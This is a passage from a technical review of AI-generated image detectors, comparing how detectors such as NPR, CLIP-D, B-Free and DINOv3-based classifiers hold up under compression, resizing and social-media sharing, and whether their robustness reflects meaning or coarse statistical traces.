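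The CVPR detector feeds phase features into a CLIP-based network, so that each can adjust the other. It can use matched pairs of original and compressed files but doesn't need them. According to PaperNotes' summary of the same title, adding the phase features and their link to CLIP raised accuracy on compressed GAN images from 64.6% to 74.7%, and the full system reached 77.4%. On compressed diffusion images it reached 65.9%, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier method. Its training fakes all came from a single GAN, so unfamiliar generators may explain the weaker result on diffusion images as much as compression does.

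## Which image detectors still work after real sharing?

To learn which detectors still work after sharing, researchers have to test them on images from before and after an upload. Dell'Anna and colleagues did this with TrueFake, a collection of 600,000 images made up of 100,000 real photographs, 320,000 fakes and 180,000 copies that were uploaded to Facebook, X and Telegram and then downloaded. The fakes come from five diffusion models and three versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that they used only for faces.

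All six detectors were trained on unshared images. The training fakes came from StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and the real photographs came from the same two collections as the test photographs. If a detector scores lower on shared images from these sources, the reason therefore cannot be an unfamiliar generator.

Dell'Anna and colleagues class three established detectors as low-level. NPR compares neighbouring pixels. R50-ND is the Corvi design from the JPEG AI test, with a first layer that keeps fine detail. MISLNet begins with filters that predict each pixel from its neighbours and keep the prediction error. They class two other detectors, both built on CLIP, as semantic. CLIP-D adds a single linear layer to CLIP's features, while Prompt2Guard (P2G) matches an image against phrases such as "a fake photo of a cat". Their own detector, R50-E2P, adds a small classifier to a frozen conventional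 network.

The table shows the share of images each detector flagged. The real faces come from FFHQ, StyleGAN2's training set, so both classes show much the same content. "JPEG in training" means some images were randomly compressed during training.

| Detector | JPEG in training | StyleGAN2 faces: before | After Facebook | Real faces: before | After Facebook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
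| NPR | no | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R50-ND | yes | 100% | 85% | 0% | 4% |
| MISLNet | yes | 100% | 72% | 1% | 59% |
| R50-E2P | yes | 99% | 66% | 4% | 26% |
| CLIP-D | yes | 94% | 80% | 5% | 21% |
| P2G | no | 93% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

NPR and P2G have little in common, but both were trained without compressed images, and both missed nearly all of these fakes after they were shared on Facebook. CLIP-D, which uses CLIP as P2G does, still caught 80%. Dell'Anna and colleagues think P2G probably failed because it was trained without JPEG compression. The two detectors also use CLIP in different ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of JPEG training, but it does show that using CLIP is not enough. It isn't necessary either, since R50-ND, which was trained on compressed, blurred and noisy images, flagged more of these fakes than CLIP-D after Facebook and far fewer of the real faces.

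Training on compressed images doesn't explain everything either. P2G collapsed only on GAN faces and still caught 77% to 97% of the diffusion images after Facebook sharing. MISLNet did train with JPEG compression, but after Facebook sharing it flagged 59% of the real faces and 57% of the other real photographs as fake, up from 1% and 3%. Testing only on fakes would have made MISLNet appear to improve, because its true positive rate rose from 61% to 76% averaged over the eight generators, and from 0% to 78% on StyleGAN3.

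CLIP-D's clearest advantage is on generators that were not in its training data. Before any sharing, it caught 96% of StyleGAN3 faces and R50-ND caught none. Over all eight generators and both sets of photographs, CLIP-D's balanced accuracy before sharing was 95%, compared with 89% for R50-ND. CLIP-D kept a lead of about 6 points on X and 10 on Telegram. On Facebook, the harshest platform, R50-ND, a low-level detector with suitable training, nearly matched it, with 87% to CLIP-D's 88%.

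The Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 images that X left untouched serve as a natural control. No detector's true positive rate on them changed by more than two points, which is a rough guide to how much these figures vary by chance. NPR caught 43% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images both before and after sharing on X, but only 8% after sharing on Facebook. On FLUX.1 images, which X compressed but did not shrink, NPR's rate fell from 86% to 18%. The losses therefore come from the processing of the file.

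### Does meaning explain the difference?

A more ambitious claim comes from Khan and Jion (2025), in *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection*. They compared a convolutional neural network (CNN), which builds up its view of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. They also built a hybrid of the two. The cut-offs came from clean images and stayed fixed while they compressed, blurred or shrank the 7,000 test images. These are the accuracies on photographs:

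| Test images | CNN, filtered | Transformer, filtered | Hybrid, unfiltered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 93.3% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 87.9% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| JPEG quality 75 | 70.7% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 61.5% | 88.4% | 85.1% |
| Reduced to half size | 56.4% | 80.5% | 62.3% |

The fixed cut-off makes this a realistic test, and the difference between the CNN and the transformer is large. Khan and Jion say this is because CNNs rely on fragile forensic traces while transformers recognize semantic patterns that survive compression, but their experiments don't establish that explanation.

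"Filtered" in the table means that the images went through a high-pass filter, which removes the coarsest patterns and so emphasizes fine detail. Khan and Jion note that the filter amplifies forensic traces and may suppress information about style. They applied it to the transformer as well as the CNN, so the transformer's results are weak evidence that it works by reading overall meaning. They report no compression results for either network without the filter, so we can't separate the filter's effect from the architecture's. The unfiltered hybrid doesn't resolve this, because it held up well under JPEG compression but lost almost 30 points when the images were halved in size.

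Khan and Jion also point out that all three detectors did better on art, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.91, than on photographs, where the AUCs were about 0.75. They take this as confirmation that semantic cues are "fundamentally more reliable". But the art set has only 973 images, with all the AI art from one source and all the human art from another, so a detector could simply learn to recognize the source, as they acknowledge. The CNN also did as well on art as the transformer did (0.907 and 0.905), although an ability to use semantic cues should have helped the transformer most on art.

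The AUCs on photographs also conflict. Single training runs of the CNN and the transformer gave 0.982 and 0.980, but the averages over three runs were 0.759 and 0.750, with standard deviations of only 0.003 and 0.014. The single and repeated runs cannot have produced equally good models. A detector that correctly classifies 93.3% of real images and 93.3% of fakes must correctly rank every real-fake pair in which it classifies both images correctly. Those make up 0.933², or 87%, of all pairs, so its AUC can't be as low as 0.76. The compression results match the single runs, so the repeated runs are little help in judging how reliable those results are.

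The measured gap may well be real for these two models, and it agrees with TrueFake that some detectors use cues that survive compression. It doesn't show that those cues are semantic. The CNN's collapse could also be due to the images used, which are a subset of GenImage, a widely used collection whose real and generated images come in different file formats.

### Detectors that learn the file format

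GenImage's photographs are JPEG files, most of them at quality 96, while its fakes are lossless PNG files. Grommelt and colleagues found this mismatch in all six collections they listed. A detector that has learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity will perform well on any test set with the same mismatch but fail on compressed fakes.

This happened when they trained a ResNet-50, the same type of CNN that Khan and Jion used, on GenImage. Saving the test fakes as JPEGs at quality 95, which removes very little, cut the average accuracy across generators to 54%. The detectors flagged almost no real photographs but classified most of the fakes as real. Khan and Jion don't report separate results for real and fake images under compression, so their CNN's fall to 61.5% could reflect traces lost to compression, a learned association between JPEG compression and real photographs, or both.

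To measure how much the format mattered, Grommelt and colleagues retrained the detectors on real photographs at quality 96 and fakes compressed to the same quality. They then tested the original and retrained detectors on images compressed to different degrees.

| Test compression | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, matched training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
| JPEG quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
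| JPEG quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

Matching the formats recovers 13 points under mild compression but fewer than 5 at quality 60, where the retrained detectors are still close to chance. So format bias makes light compression look more harmful than it is, but strong compression still removes much of the signal these detectors can use. The averages are also low because they include generators that a detector had not trained on.

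Image size can mislead detectors in the same way. Each generator in GenImage produces images of one fixed size, while the real photographs vary in size. Detectors mistook real photographs for fakes more often when the photographs were about the same size as the fakes in the training data. When Grommelt and colleagues matched the real and fake training images in both size and format, accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though the training set shrank by more than 75%.

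This suggests another possible explanation for the TrueFake results. Randomly compressing training images encourages a detector to use traces that survive compression, but it also makes the file format a less useful clue. Grommelt and colleagues suspect that the second effect explains part of the gains in earlier studies. Random compression doesn't completely remove the format bias, because the real photographs then go through JPEG compression twice and the fakes only once.

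Saving every image as JPEG isn't enough either. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined a set of FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN fakes that were all JPEG files. In the files it checked, the real images all used one quantization table and the fakes all used another, so a program could separate them perfectly using only the file header. One detector reached an AUC of 0.996 on this set, but there is no way to tell how much of that score came from traces of generation.

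A more thorough solution is to make each fake from a real photograph. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) trains a detector, B-Free, on real images and generated versions of them, so that the two classes match in content. *BIAS-ID* (2026), which tracks how detectors' scores change as compression increases, found that B-Free's scores stay stable at low and moderate JPEG levels. Three other detectors, including the CLIP-based RINE, were affected more by WebP than by JPEG, so a detector that is robust to one format may not be robust to another.

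Correcting the format bias can change conclusions about robustness even when it barely affects the ranking of detectors. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* found that after the correction, its methods kept their relative strengths on different generators, but the trend under compression, on which robustness claims depend, changed.

### One encoder, robust or fragile

The most systematic test of format bias comes from *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, which also presents a detector called SaySee. The test takes 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 public collections and makes four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG at quality 75, WebP at quality 80, and a simulated triple repost on social platforms. Choosing one version for the real images and one for the fakes gives 16 pairings. A detector that ignores format should score about the same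 if the two versions swap sides. With AUC(*a*, *b*) for real images in version *a* and fakes in version *b*, the format gap is

gap = (1/6) Σ |AUC(*a*, *b*) − AUC(*b*, *a*)|,

summed over the six ways of choosing two different versions. The table sets this beside the lowest AUC in any pairing and the average AUC on nine collections that consist mostly of images from the web and social platforms.

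| Detector | AUC on web images | Format gap | AUC in worst pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnivFD (linear classifier on CLIP) | 0.496 | 0.149 | 0.346 |
| NPR | 0.524 | 0.357 | 0.132 |
| B-Free | 0.855 | 0.076 | 0.709 |
| SimplicityPrevails (linear classifier on DINOv3) | 0.972 | 0.030 | 0.886 |
| CuRe | 0.959 | 0.006 | 0.911 |
| SaySee | 0.986 | 0.025 | 0.946 |

The AUC of 0.132 is far worse than guessing and means that, in that pairing, NPR gave real images higher "fake" scores than generated ones about 87% of the time. UnivFD, the Ojha detector from the JPEG AI test, and SimplicityPrevails both put a linear classifier on top of a pretrained encoder, yet UnivFD does no better than chance on web images and SimplicityPrevails is close to perfect. The label "semantic" fits both equally well, so it doesn't predict these results. The two detectors differ in the encoder and in the training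 fakes, which came from an early GAN for UnivFD and from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for SimplicityPrevails.

A further experiment compared training methods using the same encoder, a recent vision-language model called MoE-ViE, and the same training images from GenImage. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder had a format gap of 0.059. Fine-tuning the encoder on full-resolution crops raised the gap to 0.446, and that detector caught only 1.2% of generated images saved as JPEG. Fine-tuning on whole images shrunk to a standard size gave a gap of only 0.054, probably because shrinking destroys the compression traces that the crops preserve.

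Compressing the training fakes with the same JPEG settings as the real photographs also helped. With PE, another recent encoder, this cut the linear classifier's gap from 0.182 to 0.089 and raised its worst AUC from 0.575 to 0.771. Its average AUC over the 24 collections hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have shown the improvement. The fine-tuned MoE-ViE detector still had a gap of 0.352 after the same treatment, so matching JPEG settings doesn't always remove the dependence on format.

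SaySee avoids learning from fakes at all. It converts paired descriptions, such as "an AI-generated painting of an animal" and "a painting of an animal made by a human artist", into lists of numbers with a vision-language model, and averages the differences to obtain a direction *w*. If *z*(*x*) is the model's representation of image *x*, the score is

*s*(*x*) = ⟨*z*(*x*), *w*⟩ − *b*(*z*(*x*)).

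The first term measures how far the image lies along that direction. The second corrects for format, image type and subject, and the developers estimate it from real images alone. For the format part, they saved photographs at 7 sizes with 19 compression settings and measured how each combination shifted the score. In the format test, SaySee's AUC was 0.986 when both classes were unprocessed and 0.959 when both had gone through the triple repost. Defining the direction with words does not establish that the detector responds to what an image shows, since the encoder also represents compression and other low-level properties.

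### Images collected from the web

In controlled tests, researchers launder known images. Benchmarks of images from the web are closer to real use, but they mix the effects of platform processing with the effects of unfamiliar generators and different subjects. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, used AIGIBench to test detectors in both situations. They retrained 11 detectors on images from an early GAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on 25 sets of images.

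When Li and colleagues saved the test images at JPEG quality 50, nine of the 11 detectors caught fewer than 8% of the fakes, and most caught fewer than 2%. CLIPDetection, a classifier on CLIP features, did best, but the share of fakes it caught still fell from 71.5% to 33.0%. Its false positive rate also fell, from 26.7% to 8.9%, while its average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, fell only from 75.6% to 71.6%. Most of the drop in fakes caught therefore comes from a cut-off that no longer suits the compressed images. For SAFE, the most accurate detector on clean images, average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, about the level of guessing, so adjusting the cut-off would not help.

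On the benchmark's social-media images, CLIPDetection again caught the most fakes, at 55.5%, but it also flagged 46.7% of the real images. SAFE flagged only 0.4% of the real images but caught just 16.4% of the fakes. SAFE had slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 58% against 54%, but neither detector would be much use to a platform that had to judge every upload.

Better training data and processing raise these scores considerably. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) built ITW-SM, a test set of 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, half of them AI-generated. They retrained four detectors with and without augmentation, which randomly alters training images, for example by compressing or blurring them.

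| Detector | Main evidence | AUC without augmentation | AUC with augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | neighbouring pixels | 0.689 | 0.760 |
| DMID | fine detail, two conventional networks | 0.822 | 0.923 |
| SPAI | frequency spectrum | 0.915 | 0.981 |
| RINE | pretrained encoder, here DINOv2 | 0.937 | 0.982 |

Augmentation helped every type of detector on these images and let the spectral detector match the pretrained-encoder one. The choice of training images mattered even more. RINE's AUC was 0.835 when Konstantinidou and colleagues trained it on laboratory fakes and 0.977 when they used AI images collected from Twitter. But augmentation lowered RINE's AUC from 0.922 to 0.873 on Chameleon, a set of images from online art communities.

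Konstantinidou and colleagues took the real images from verified accounts and the AI images from accounts known for posting AI work, and deliberately kept images whose content might reveal their origin. AI artists and verified accounts probably post images that differ in subject and style, so a high AUC on ITW-SM may reflect those differences as well as surviving artifacts. Many other web collections have the same weakness, including those that gather fakes through hashtags such as #aiart.

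According to *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), forgeries that actually circulate are harder to detect because they combine photographic realism with local edits and varied histories of sharing. Existing web collections don't fully represent that mix. Those drawn from creators and AI communities can favour works that show off a generator's abilities, and their content may differ from everyday photographs. Testing with a single upload also misses the added challenge of repeated sharing. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent images through messaging and social platforms two to six times. On its test set, which also includes re-photographed images, SimplicityPrevails has an AUC of 0.913 and SaySee has an AUC of 0.967.

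These results are strong compared with those of detectors from a few years ago, but they are worse on images from new generators. With one fixed threshold, SaySee detects 93.8% of the AI images in the web collections and wrongly flags 2.5% of the real ones. On collections from the latest generators, it detects 76.5% of the AI images and wrongly flags 1.5% of the real ones. Its hardest collection consists largely of generated text layouts, half of which the dataset's makers had processed and enlarged. It detects 17.8% of that collection, missing 72% of the original files and 92% of the processed ones.

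## Do "semantic" image detectors actually read meaning?

The robustness of pretrained-encoder detectors supports DARPA's argument only if the detectors respond to errors in meaning rather than to statistical traces that survive compression. An ordinary benchmark can't distinguish these explanations. Separating them requires experiments that change the traces while keeping the content the same, or the reverse.

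### One layer on a frozen encoder

If the frozen encoder gives an image x the features z₁(x) to zₙ(x), the detector's score is

s(x) = w₁z₁(x) + … + wₙzₙ(x) + b,

and training sets only the weights w and the constant b. CLIP learned its features by matching images to captions, while DINOv3 learned from images alone.

Cozzolino and colleagues built such detectors on several encoders. They shrank every image to 224×224 pixels and trained on 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes and as many photographs, without adding any compressed or blurred copies. They tested on ten generators, nine of which were absent from training. With the largest DINOv3 model, the average AUC was 0.988, and the lowest was 0.922, on Adobe's Firefly. Smaller models did worse, with a mid-sized DINOv3 averaging 0.941 and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, averaging 0.849. One generator, PixelDiT, has no autoencoder, yet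 the largest model separated its images from photographs almost perfectly, so the detector can't depend entirely on a decoder's fingerprint.

This detector is also robust to resizing and to JPEG compression down to quality 55, which hardly changed its balanced accuracy. Strong blur and strong noise made it miss many more fakes, but it rarely flagged real photographs under any of these changes. Passing real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder also had little effect on how it classified them.

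Results like these led people to think that detectors use semantics. The detector still works after compression removes fine detail and leaves the content, and its encoder is known to represent content, so it seems natural to conclude that the detector uses content. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* draws a similar inference from a failure. A single layer on frozen DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, did poorly on fakes matched in content to real photographs. The paper suggests that this is because the encoder's last layer captures high-level semantics, while low-level artifacts show up in earlier layers.

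A third possibility, missing from this argument, is that the detectors may respond to coarse patterns, such as slow variations in tone across a wall or a sky. A generator can get the statistics of these patterns slightly wrong without drawing anything implausible. Using an encoder also doesn't guarantee robustness, since P2G's performance collapsed on faces shared on Facebook.

### The same photograph, regenerated

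To separate content from traces, Cozzolino and colleagues took real photographs and had a diffusion model redraw them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, takes these steps without adding new randomness, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Each step computes

x_τ = √(1 − β_τ) · x̂ + √β_τ · ε̂, where x̂ = (x_t − √β_t · ε̂) / √(1 − β_t).

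x_t is the image's compact code at step t, β_t sets how much noise it contains, and ε̂ is the network's estimate of that noise. The second formula subtracts the estimated noise to estimate the clean code, x̂. The first formula then mixes x̂ with a smaller amount of noise to get the code at the next step, τ.

DDIM inversion runs the same formula in reverse. It adds noise to a real photograph's code up to a chosen depth k, and ordinary generation from that point produces a copy of the photograph. The copy is nearly identical at a shallow depth, but at the full depth, T, accumulated errors often change the content.

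The experiment used 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Every copy passes through the autoencoder, even at depth zero, so any change in score with depth must come from the diffusion steps.

Two measures of similarity to the original, one based on pixel error and one on perceived difference, barely changed up to about half depth and then worsened. The detector's average score rose much earlier and passed the default cut-off of 0.5 while the copies still looked like the photographs. The detector can therefore classify an image with no semantic errors as generated.

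That doesn't prove the detector ignores mistakes when they are present. Each copy keeps the sensible scene of a real photograph, so the detector had few mistakes to respond to. The similarity measures might also miss a small garbled sign or distant face. But the autoencoder can garble such details, and the scores were low at depth zero, where it acts alone.

### Which part of the picture matters

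Cozzolino and colleagues next made hybrids from photographs and their Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies from depth 0.4T, using only pairs in which the detector had classified the copy as fake. Each hybrid combined the coarse patterns of one image with the fine patterns of the other. They varied the frequency at which the hybrid switched from one image to the other, and repeated the test with three detectors, based on DINOv3, a lightly adapted DINOv3 and MetaCLIP 2.

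In all three, the verdict depended mostly on the coarse patterns. Hybrids with generated coarse patterns and real fine detail scored as fake, while the scores of the reverse combination moved towards real. Replacing only the frequencies from 0 to 0.05 with those of the photograph changed the verdict from fake to real. Moving the boundary beyond 0.25 made no further difference.

If these frequencies are in cycles per pixel, the usual unit, 0.05 corresponds to patterns at least 20 pixels long. These patterns are far coarser than the traces that NPR and similar detectors use, and JPEG compression largely preserves them.

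Resizing may be a simpler explanation for the plateau above 0.25. The photographs were 512 pixels wide, and the detector's standard preparation shrinks images to 224. A resizer that filters properly then removes detail above about 0.22 cycles per pixel (0.5 × 224/512). The experiment shows that coarse traces are sufficient for detection. But if Cozzolino and colleagues used the same preparation here, the encoder never received the finest traces, so the experiment can't show that it relies more on coarse traces than on the finest ones.

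The detector's shrinking of its input may also explain part of its robustness. When Facebook reduces a picture to 720 pixels wide, it removes detail that the detector would have discarded anyway. A detector that works from a thumbnail can be unaffected by the loss of fine detail whether or not it responds to meaning.

### Fewer directions of variation

The third analysis asks what is statistically different about the regenerated images. Cozzolino and colleagues cut the images' codes into blocks and measured how the blocks vary across the whole set. This gives D independent directions with variances λ₁ to λ_D. Effective dimensionality (ED) summarizes how evenly the variation is spread:

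ED = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), where pⱼ = λⱼ / Σ λᵢ.

Each pⱼ is one direction's share of the total variance. If four directions have equal shares, ED is 4. If one direction holds 85% of the variance and the other three hold 5% each, ED is about 1.8, so the set behaves almost as if it had two directions.

For both generators, ED fell as inversion went deeper, was lowest at around three quarters of full depth, and then partly recovered. The average variance of the codes also fell. The copies therefore differ from one another in fewer ways than the original photographs do, even though each copy shows a plausible scene.

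This is a property of a collection, so it doesn't explain how a detector recognizes a single image. ED falls as the score rises, which suggests a link, but Cozzolino and colleagues didn't test whether the missing variation causes the higher score. They also say they have no complete mathematical description of the coarse traces, and that the inversion results cover only two versions of one generator.

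### Learning what AI images look like

The encoders' pretraining data may also have included generated images. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, report that pages from two AI-art sites, Civitai and Liblib, became much more common in the web archive Common Crawl from 2023. On four collections of web images, their classifier averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy with DINOv3 as the encoder, compared with 63.6% for the same design with DINOv2. They attribute much of the difference to exposure to generated images during pretraining, but note that they didn't run a controlled pretraining experiment.

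Exposure can't fully explain the accuracy, which also rose with model size within the DINOv3 family. DINOv3 also cannot have learned from PixelDiT images, because PixelDiT came out later, though it could still have learned features that many generators have in common.

*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Cai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI images from online art communities with a list of short text labels. The closest label was "AI generated" for MetaCLIP 2, Perception Encoder (PE) and MoE-ViE, "modern design" for OpenCLIP, and "genuine" for SigLIP 2.

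Cai and colleagues used this association to build a better detector. They started the classifier's weights from the encoder's representations of "AI generated" and "a real photo" instead of from random values. With MoE-ViE, this raised balanced accuracy on nine sets of web images from 81.4% to 98.5%. Without any detector training, the two phrases gave 91.6%. When the phrases were swapped between the classes before training, balanced accuracy was 37.5%.

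This is semantic in the sense that the encoder has connected a visual appearance with a concept. But the concept is where an image came from, and the encoder could have linked it to anything that recurs in images captioned as AI-generated, such as a glossy style, a common subject or a coarse statistical trace. The encoder need not detect that a shadow is wrong. Captions aren't essential either, since DINOv3 learned without them, and *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that recent results favour such purely visual encoders.

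Content can also affect a detector that cannot recognize mistakes in an image. In *Breaking Semantic Artifacts for Generalized AI-generated Image Detection*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a conventional network on real and generated bedrooms. It detected every generated bedroom in the test but no generated churches. It still ranked the generated churches above the real ones almost perfectly, with an average precision of 99.9%. The change of subject had pushed all the church scores far below the cut-off without removing the difference between real and generated images.

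Zheng and colleagues use "semantic artifacts" to mean traces tied to a type of scene or to how a dataset's makers prepared it, rather than mistakes in what a picture shows. Cutting each image into patches and shuffling them breaks up the scene but keeps the local traces. This raised accuracy on bedrooms from 50.0% to 94.2% for a network trained on churches, but accuracy on churches only from 50.0% to 51.2% for a network trained on bedrooms.

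### When only part of the image is generated

Nebioglu and colleagues studied this question using local edits, in which a generator repaints one region of a real photograph. Their Inpainting Exchange benchmark contains 30,000 sets of three matched images. The first is the original photograph, and the second is an ordinary edited version, in which the generator's autoencoder has slightly altered the whole picture. The third has the same generated region as the second, but everything outside that region matches the original photograph exactly. All three went through the same JPEG compression.

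A detector that responds to the generated content should do about equally well on both edited versions. The table gives balanced accuracies for five of the 14 detectors and both commercial services.

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary edits | Accuracy, original surroundings | Edits flagged, ordinary | Edits flagged, original surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corvi | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
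| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| Hive | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |

C2P-CLIP, which adapts CLIP with text prompts, lost 13 points. UnivFD, a single layer on frozen CLIP, lost almost nothing, but it was already performing close to chance. Across all the systems, those that did best on ordinary edits lost the most.

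Nebioglu and colleagues also passed real photographs through the autoencoder without generating anything. Corvi's detector flagged 91% of them, up from 1% of the untouched photographs. DDA, a detector based on DINOv2, flagged 94%. C2P-CLIP flagged 68%, compared with about 27% of untouched photographs, a rate inferred from its results in the main test. So even a CLIP-based detector can rely heavily on the autoencoder's trace.

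B-Free is an exception, because it clearly still finds something in the generated region when the surroundings are original. It catches 51% of edits covering up to 5% of the picture and 99% of those covering more than 40%. Nebioglu and colleagues play down the 51% as chance performance, but B-Free wrongly flags only about 3% of real photographs, and a detector guessing at that rate would catch only about 3% of the edits.

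A detector that gives one score to a whole picture can miss a small edit because the surrounding pixels drown out its signal. Half the edits in the benchmark cover less than about 4% of the image. When Nebioglu and colleagues gave another CLIP-based detector only the generated region, its accuracy was about 87% for both edited versions. On whole images, it was 66% for ordinary edits and 56% for edits with the original surroundings. The generated region therefore carries evidence, but this test doesn't show whether that evidence is a trace or a mistake of meaning.

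### Do the two studies conflict?

The DINOv3 detector flags 4.5% of photographs that have passed through an autoencoder, while DDA flags 94%. DDA's training fakes were photographs that had passed through an autoencoder, so it learned to classify that change as fake. The DINOv3 detector was trained on fully generated images, with all but its last layer frozen. Nebioglu and colleagues did not test a DINOv3 detector trained the way DDA was.

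Zhou and colleagues found that modern frozen encoders do poorly both on images that have merely passed through an autoencoder and on local edits. The first finding is much the same as Cozzolino and colleagues' low false positive rate, because failing to flag an autoencoder copy counts as an error or a success depending on whether the copy is considered fake or real.

The tasks differ too. In the inversion study, diffusion steps redraw the whole picture, so coarse traces can appear anywhere. In a local edit, the model leaves the autoencoder's code for the surroundings almost unchanged, and nearly all of the change there comes from the autoencoder itself. A frozen DINOv3 detector would probably miss many small edits even when the surroundings have passed through the autoencoder, so restoring the original surroundings could lower its accuracy only a little.

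The studies are therefore compatible. They examined different detectors and different kinds of fake, so one found traces mostly in fine detail and the other found them in coarser patterns. The detectors' verdicts didn't depend on an implausible object or scene in either study.

### Plausible and implausible fakes

The AIGI-Now benchmark seems to offer a direct test, because it has one set labelled "pix" for pixel artifacts and one labelled "sem" for semantics. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Align, Don't Blend*, made both sets from COCO photographs and their captions. For pix, they gave the captions to recent generators and matched the JPEG settings of the fakes to those of the photographs. For sem, they first had a language model rewrite the captions to include something impossible or contradictory. They then shrank all the images in this set, real and fake, to 40% of their size,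 added noise and slight blur, compressed them at JPEG quality 80 and enlarged them again.

Cai and colleagues tested many detectors on both sets. These are the average balanced accuracies over nine generators:

| Detector | Basis | Pix | Sem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPR | neighbouring pixels | 73.7% | 50.1% |
| DDA | DINOv2 trained on autoencoder copies | 83.4% | 56.8% |
| OpenCLIP | frozen encoder, one layer | 91.9% | 80.7% |
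| DINOv3 | frozen encoder, one layer | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| PE | frozen encoder, one layer | 98.0% | 91.3% |

The artifact detectors fall to chance or close to it on sem, while the frozen encoders keep most or all of their accuracy. Sem differs from pix in two ways, because its fakes are implausible and all its images are degraded. Neither set contains plausible fakes with heavy degradation or implausible fakes without it, so this comparison leaves unclear which change matters and whether the encoders recognize impossible scenes.

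Coarse traces alone could explain the result. Shrinking an image to 40% of its size keeps patterns of up to about 0.2 cycles per pixel, including those below 0.05, where changes reversed the verdict in the hybrid experiment. The added noise is substantial and may hide some of these traces, but it is spread over all frequencies, so the sem images are not free of artifacts. They may also contain a content-choice signal, because surreal scenes are rare in COCO and a detector could associate them with AI art without working out what is impossible about them.

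A separate experiment by Chen and colleagues makes the semantic explanation less likely. They trained six models to recognize implausible, degraded fakes and tested them on a generator absent from the training data. They rated Qwen-VL, a model that can describe and reason about images in words, strong; DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 moderate; and CLIP and a conventional network weak. The order was nearly reversed on pixel artifacts, with DINOv2 and DINOv3 strong and Qwen-VL weak.

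CLIP was poor at recognizing new implausible images even after being trained to do so. Yet the OpenCLIP detector, which Cai and colleagues trained on ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, scored 80.7% on sem. It would be surprising if training on ordinary images had produced a skill that direct training did not. The two experiments used different versions of CLIP and different training methods, so this is a reason to doubt that the detector reads meaning, but it doesn't prove that it doesn't.

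### At least three groups of signal

For images, the evidence supports at least three groups of signals, which laundering affects differently. The usual division into artifact and semantic signals is too coarse.

| Group | Example | Under ordinary sharing | Under harsher processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-detail traces | regular patterns left by enlargement, missing sensor noise | often weakened or erased | mostly gone |
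| Low- and mid-frequency traces | reduced variety in coarse patterns | largely survive resizing and moderate JPEG | weakened by strong blur or noise |
| Faults of meaning | tubes that connect to nothing, shadows that disagree | remain if the fault is large enough | depend on what stays visible |

The groups classify signals, and one detector can use signals from more than one group. R50-ND was designed to keep fine detail but still performed well on Facebook images, probably because training on degraded images made it rely more on robust traces. Content-choice signals may form a fourth group, but none of these experiments isolated them.

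In the comparison between artifact and semantic signals, the robustness of frozen encoders is mostly evidence for the middle group, the low- and mid-frequency traces. These traces have a weakness that compression tests don't reveal. A generator that reproduced the full variety of real photographs would no longer leave them, even in an unaltered file.

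## Can people and vision-language models spot mistakes of meaning in degraded images?

Frozen encoders still work on shared images, but probably not because they detect mistakes. Testing whether mistakes of meaning survive sharing requires methods and observers that look for them. The candidates are geometric tests, people, and vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images in words.

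*GenShield* (2026) presents a system that detects generated images and repairs their faults. Its checklist covers most mistakes that anyone can check by eye. For anatomy, the checker counts fingers, compares the two pupils and follows each limb to the body. Text should be legible, and the straight edges of buildings should converge as perspective requires. Shadows should be consistent with the position of the light, reflections should match the scene, and objects should touch the ground they stand on.

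These checks need different amounts of detail. The pupil of an eye in a group photograph may be only three or four pixels wide, so a single resize can remove it, and small print is as easily lost. A pedestrian's shadow may be several hundred pixels long. Checking shadows and perspective also involves comparing positions that are far apart in the picture, and compression hardly moves them. Mistakes in shadows and perspective should therefore be the mistakes of meaning most likely to survive laundering.

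### Where the shadow lines meet

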